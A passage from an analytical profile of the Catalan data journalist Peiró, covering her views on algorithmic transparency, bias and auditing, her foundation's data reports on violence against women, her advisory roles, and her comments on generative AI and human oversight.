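Early in the chapter, Peiró writes that people will trust technology because society would not evolve otherwise, and because technology has always moved humanity forward. She then says that people must know its benefits and risks to trust it, and that only then can they be critical and choose what "dose" of technology they want. This makes trust depend on understanding, which can also give people reasons to refuse a system.

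This is sensible, but her appeal to history undermines it. If technology had always brought progress, there would be little need for criticism, and St George's and Amazon are her own counterexamples. In her more cautious final section, she writes that people have lost trust, especially after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, illegally used the data of fifty million people. Drawing on the computer scientist Núria Oliver, she blames the lack of transparency on companies that protect their algorithms, administrations that give transparency too little importance, citizens who don't know enough to follow an explanation, and deep learning itself.

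Better-informed citizens would solve only part of the problem. Carlos Castillo told Peiró that individuals have very few ways to know whether a biased algorithm has affected them. If she didn't appear in a LinkedIn search for journalists in Barcelona, for example, she couldn't tell why, because finding out would take a large study.

A school in Badalona, near Barcelona, used facial recognition for seven years to check whether pupils had arrived, and texted parents if they hadn't. Most families approved. The school dropped the system after APDCAT opened an investigation. Mònica Vilasau, a law lecturer, explained that parental consent was not enough, because the school also had to assess the effects and consider alternatives. Families could see the cameras and knew what they were for, but it took a regulator to challenge them.

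Several of the fourteen experts in the ethics section want some form of inspection. López de Mántaras wants the Catalan government to certify algorithms that could seriously harm people, much as cars must pass a roadworthiness test. He said Catalonia had no body to do this. Carles Ramió, a political scientist at Pompeu Fabra University, wants public bodies to check their algorithms with a team that understands both ethics and technology, and to publish the ones they buy from companies. Castillo suggested that APDCAT might help. In its recommendations, APDCAT doesn't address certification. It asks supervisory authorities to acquire enough technical knowledge and to inform the public, and admits that investigators may need outside experts.

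Stricter control isn't everyone's priority. Petia Radeva, who works on computer vision at the University of Barcelona, complained that the GDPR hinders medical researchers, yet she knew of no multinational it had ruined for misusing data. She wants people to donate data to science as they donate blood. Ramió thinks that only intensive use of artificial intelligence can sustain the welfare state as the population ages. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, asks why a government should spend money on predicting crime rather than on schools, a question that certifying a crime prediction program as fair would not answer.

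The experts also disagree about who should answer for mistakes. Golobardes and the philosopher Victòria Camps assign responsibility to whoever orders the algorithm and sets its purpose. Gibert would hold the designer responsible if the program doesn't change once in use. If it keeps learning, she thinks the designer can't foresee everything it might do, and she proposes an audit to find out where the failure arose. Domingo describes how vague instructions pass from the client to an analyst and then to a programmer, and says that the client and the analyst rarely check the result.

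Peiró counts responsibility, bias and the lack of explanations among her unresolved dilemmas. She ends by urging citizens to demand artificial intelligence that is fair, secure and open to audit, but she doesn't say who should audit it.

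## Foundation work, teaching and advice on AI ethics since 2020

In 2020, Peiró and the visual journalist Xaquín Veira founded the Visualization for Transparency Foundation (ViT), based in Girona. Veira had led the visuals team at *The Guardian*. Universidad Pablo de Olavide's *Researchers* lists him as president and her as chief executive. The Org, a business directory, lists her as director from September 2020, but datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives only the year.

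The foundation has at most ten employees. It advises public bodies, research institutes and the media on presenting data clearly, develops tools for evaluating public policies and supports journalistic investigations. In 2014, Peiró had hoped that citizens would learn to analyse data for themselves. With ViT's approach, someone else does the analysis and citizens only have to read a chart. This is easier for them, but they have to trust whoever drew it, so it makes sense that the foundation also promotes "graphicacy", the ability to read and use charts and maps. Advising administrations while campaigning to hold them to account creates some tension, since a small organisation may not want to upset its clients.

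An undated CCCB profile calls Peiró the foundation's co-director, apparently an earlier title. She was its executive director in the 2024–25 academic year, when Gómez de Porras (2025) interviewed her for a degree thesis, *Anàlisi de la implantació d'eines d'intel·ligència artificial en la comunicació interna*.

### Data on violence against women

Peiró, Veira and the documentary maker Rocío Minvielle produced *Desprotegides, malgrat tot* ("Unprotected, in Spite of Everything"), an interactive report on violence against women in Catalonia. They used public data and interviewed women who had suffered violence and professionals who work to detect and prevent it. Fundació puntCAT, which is funded by selling .cat internet addresses, gave them technical support.

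Fundació .cat's undated announcement, *"Desprotegides, malgrat tot" an interactive report on violence against women*, gives the report's main figures. An estimated 201,210 women, or one in 16, had been in a serious situation of violence in the previous year, more than 75,000 of them in a very serious one. About 23,000 filed a report, and the court proceedings took around two years. Some 5,200 women asked for a protection order, and the courts granted one to half of them.

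By these numbers, there is about one report for every nine women in a serious situation. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an estimate and the second is a count of cases, but even with a large error, most of the violence would still not reach the courts.

Catalonia had also imposed the fewest protection orders in Spain for a decade. This must mean the smallest share of requests granted, since several Spanish regions have less than a tenth of Catalonia's population. A gap that lasts ten years under the same national law needs an explanation, and the courts are best placed to give one. The judges weren't necessarily wrong to refuse, because Catalan women may have applied in more cases where the evidence was weak.

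A woman who is refused a protection order can't tell from her own case whether a judge in another region would have granted it. Carlos Castillo had made the same point about algorithms when he told Peiró that someone missing from a LinkedIn search could not find out why. In both situations, somebody has to compare many decisions, which requires public data about them. *Desprotegides* could use data that were already public, but public bodies had released very little about their algorithms.

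The report used public data to argue that Catalonia had spent far too little on eradicating violence against women, both before the financial crisis and since. This claim is harder to establish. Violence had not decreased over the decade, according to Fundació .cat, but that could also mean that the money went to the wrong things. The professionals asked for better coordination as well as more resources, which suggests that they saw both problems. To find out whether existing policies work, a question the report does raise, the government would need to follow what happens to women after they receive help, much as Barcelona's social services needed to find out whether their aid had worked.

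In 2020 the Association of Women Journalists of Catalonia gave Peiró its good practice prize for non-sexist communication, for her data-based reports on sexist violence. According to the University at Albany's library project, she also won Barcelona City Council's Montserrat Roig Award with Veira, Minvielle and Francina Cortés for *Unprotected childhood* (2020), an investigation of violence against minors.

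### Teaching and advisory posts

The ViT Foundation and the University of Girona's foundation created a master's degree called Visual Tools to Empower Citizens. Peiró became co-director of the degree and taught its course on ethics and democratic culture. She also taught on the university's master's degree in data science. CTG UAlbany describes her as a doctoral candidate at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. She told Gómez de Porras that she was investigating AI systems that had harmed people, but didn't say whether this was for her doctorate.

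Peiró sits on the advisory council of the Observatory for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia (OEIAC), which is also a university chair, directed by Albert Sabater Coll of the University of Girona. The observatory can study algorithms and recommend changes, but it lacks the powers of a regulator such as APDCAT, whose investigation was enough to make the Badalona school drop facial recognition. In *Ètica i transparència en l'ús de la IA a les universitats*, Sabater Coll (2026) argues that AI is not new, but that the popularity of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, demands a clear response from universities, including training.

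Peiró's work with the ethics committee of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya may involve her more directly in decisions. University ethics committees usually review research plans before the work starts, and researchers may need their approval. But such a committee deals with the university's own research and has no authority over the software a prison or job centre already uses.

Peiró also sits on the advisory council of *Empowering Communities*, the University at Albany's project on public libraries, civic engagement and AI. The project is close to her own work, since libraries serve many people who would never attend a course on data. The Catalan government's heritage department lists two further roles, one on an advisory board for Oxfam Intermón's programme on global digital justice and one in Algorights, a network that promotes human rights in AI. The effect of this advice is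 hard to measure because advisory councils seldom publish who recommended what or whether anyone followed it.

### "Smart, sustainable and ethical cities"

In the second half of 2022, Peiró wrote again about Barcelona's algorithms in *Smart, sustainable and ethical cities*, an essay for issue 124 of Barcelona Metròpolis. It opens in 2040, with drone taxis over the hill of Montjuïc and a "central brain" at the city council that analyses data from self-driving cars, street furniture and cameras on every corner. There are fewer accidents, ambulances arrive sooner, and people check that everything is working properly. Peiró based the scene on pilot tests and thought it would soon become reality.

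The present she describes is much less advanced. In 2011, a street in Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona, became known as Catalonia's first smart street. It had parking sensors, a solar-powered bin that compacted rubbish and a motion-activated street light. A decade later, smart cities were still in their infancy. Peiró blames this largely on a lack of "data culture", especially in government, which the pandemic had exposed. Data is often called the new oil, she writes, but nobody has trained us to use it.

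Her most convincing example is MARIO, a program that sorts residents' queries to Barcelona City Council. Before MARIO, staff had to reassign half of all requests, and municipal sources said that its success rate was over 85%. If the two figures measure the same thing, misdirected requests fell from 50% to less than 15%. A mistake does little harm, because staff can forward the query, and is soon noticed, because the query reaches the wrong department. Mistakes by the social services algorithm, which Peiró mentions next, can do more harm and are harder to notice, because a family that gets the wrong kind of help may never learn that there was another kind.

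MARIO appears in the Urban Artificial Intelligence Atlas, which covered 106 projects from 36 cities when it opened in July 2022. At about three projects per city, the list was probably far from complete. Residents can use an atlas like this to learn that a system exists, but to question its results they would also need to know its data, criteria and error rates.

Peiró's answer is "technological humanism", which means putting technology at the service of people. She wants public policies that protect the quality, privacy and security of data. She also wants citizens to take part while a system is still an idea, because she thinks this always works better than consulting them about a finished product. This is good practical advice, since a council will be more reluctant to scrap a system it has paid for than to drop an idea.

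However, the essay has no example of residents changing or stopping a project. Peiró also writes that "we can do nothing but trust" in the technology's potential, and if that were true, there would be little point in asking residents what they think. Her 2040 scene has the same weakness, because there is a camera on every corner and nobody objects.

She adds that technology is neither good nor bad and that its consequences depend on how we use it. In 2020 she had made the stronger point that algorithms are not neutral either. The essay's examples support her earlier view, as they include facial recognition that discriminates against black people and recruitment tools that penalise women.

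### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, soon became the main subject of public debate. In October 2024, Peiró spoke about AI and cultural heritage at La Pedrera in Barcelona. In her slides, *Patrimoni cultural i IA* (2024), she calls for an end to the "anthropomorphic" view of AI, which treats machines as human. But she defines AI as making machines work and react like humans, which tends to encourage that view.

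The past errors Peiró listed include the first wrongful arrest after a faulty facial recognition match, a program that gave more weight to the school than to the pupil, and another that used irrelevant variables to award benefits. People chose the data and the variables, so these failures can be explained without imagining a machine with intentions of its own. Peiró quoted Ramón López de Mántaras, who had said that the problem was Dr Frankenstein, not AI. She also pointed her audience to a 2022 article she had written with Ricardo Baeza-Yates on whether it is possible to end algorithmic bias.

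She was more hopeful about heritage itself. HYPERION, a project the European Union funded from 2019 to 2023, used AI to help researchers detect threats to monuments from earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and climate change. Another tool, from Historic Environment Scotland, modelled masonry walls, but she warned that where the data came from could bias the results. A program trained on Scottish stonework might, for example, misread a wall in Girona. She also worried that overusing AI could make new cultural work more uniform, and that too few heritage professionals were trained to use it well.

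Training is also central to Peiró's interview for Gómez de Porras's thesis on how companies communicate with their employees. The interview is the most recent dated account of her views. Peiró said AI had not yet transformed this communication in Catalonia, where more than 90% of companies are small or medium-sized and often lack the money, time or knowledge to adopt it. Large companies had been exploring the tools for a couple of years. The bank CaixaBank, for instance, told Gómez de Porras it had more than 100 people working full-time on generative AI.

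Peiró thought the tools were very useful for preparing reports, transcribing interviews and spotting trends in an industry, but that people should use them only where they could recognise a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about data analysis shouldn't ask AI to analyse data, she said, because they would not suspect an error. This rule is sensible for work that a company intends to publish, but too strict for everyday questions, where people can often check an answer elsewhere even if they couldn't have produced it themselves.

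Bias is a harder problem for her test, as she partly recognised. She had a marketing class with students from many countries ask an image generator for a Peruvian couple. The picture was full of folkloric clichés, and the women generally looked much more deformed than the men. A Catalan company might have put it on a poster without noticing anything wrong, even if it had expert designers. One classroom exercise can't show how often this happens, and image generators have changed quickly since, but it shows why a company might want people from different backgrounds to look at the results.

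Bias may not be visible in written text or a selection of CVs. Peiró asked how she could know that a recruitment tool wasn't discriminating against one gender. She could find out only by comparing the results for men and women, so the company needs records as well as well-trained staff.

She was firmest about keeping a person in the process. Someone she interviewed for her research on harmful AI had told her it was horrible to think of a system awarding social benefits with no official behind it. Peiró agreed, and compared it to phoning a public office for help and reaching one recorded menu after another. She said that people make these tools and people make mistakes, so someone has to be there to detect the errors.

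An official who approved every result, as police officers nearly always did with VioGén, would meet this demand without helping anyone. Peiró's demand would be more useful if public bodies also applied her test for users to benefits. The official would need to know enough about the rules and the applicant to recognise a wrong decision, and have the time and authority to correct it. This would reduce the savings that make automation attractive, but otherwise applicants would have to find the errors themselves.

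Peiró advised companies not to introduce AI without telling their staff. She thought employees should not feel their jobs were threatened if companies let them try the tools, trained them and explained the purpose openly. She regarded this as a problem of communication between a company and its staff, and said AI had nothing to do with it.

Ulises Cortés, a professor of AI at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya whom Gómez de Porras also interviewed, was less reassuring. He blamed employers who want to cut costs and the lack of laws that would give them a reason to keep jobs. He said that each time we train a machine to do something better than a person, we take away at least one job. That is too simple, because a company may use the time it saves to do more work with the same staff. But he is right that openness can't remove a real threat. If a company plans to replace its communications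 team, explaining the plan clearly will give the team good reason to worry, but also time to negotiate or look for other work.
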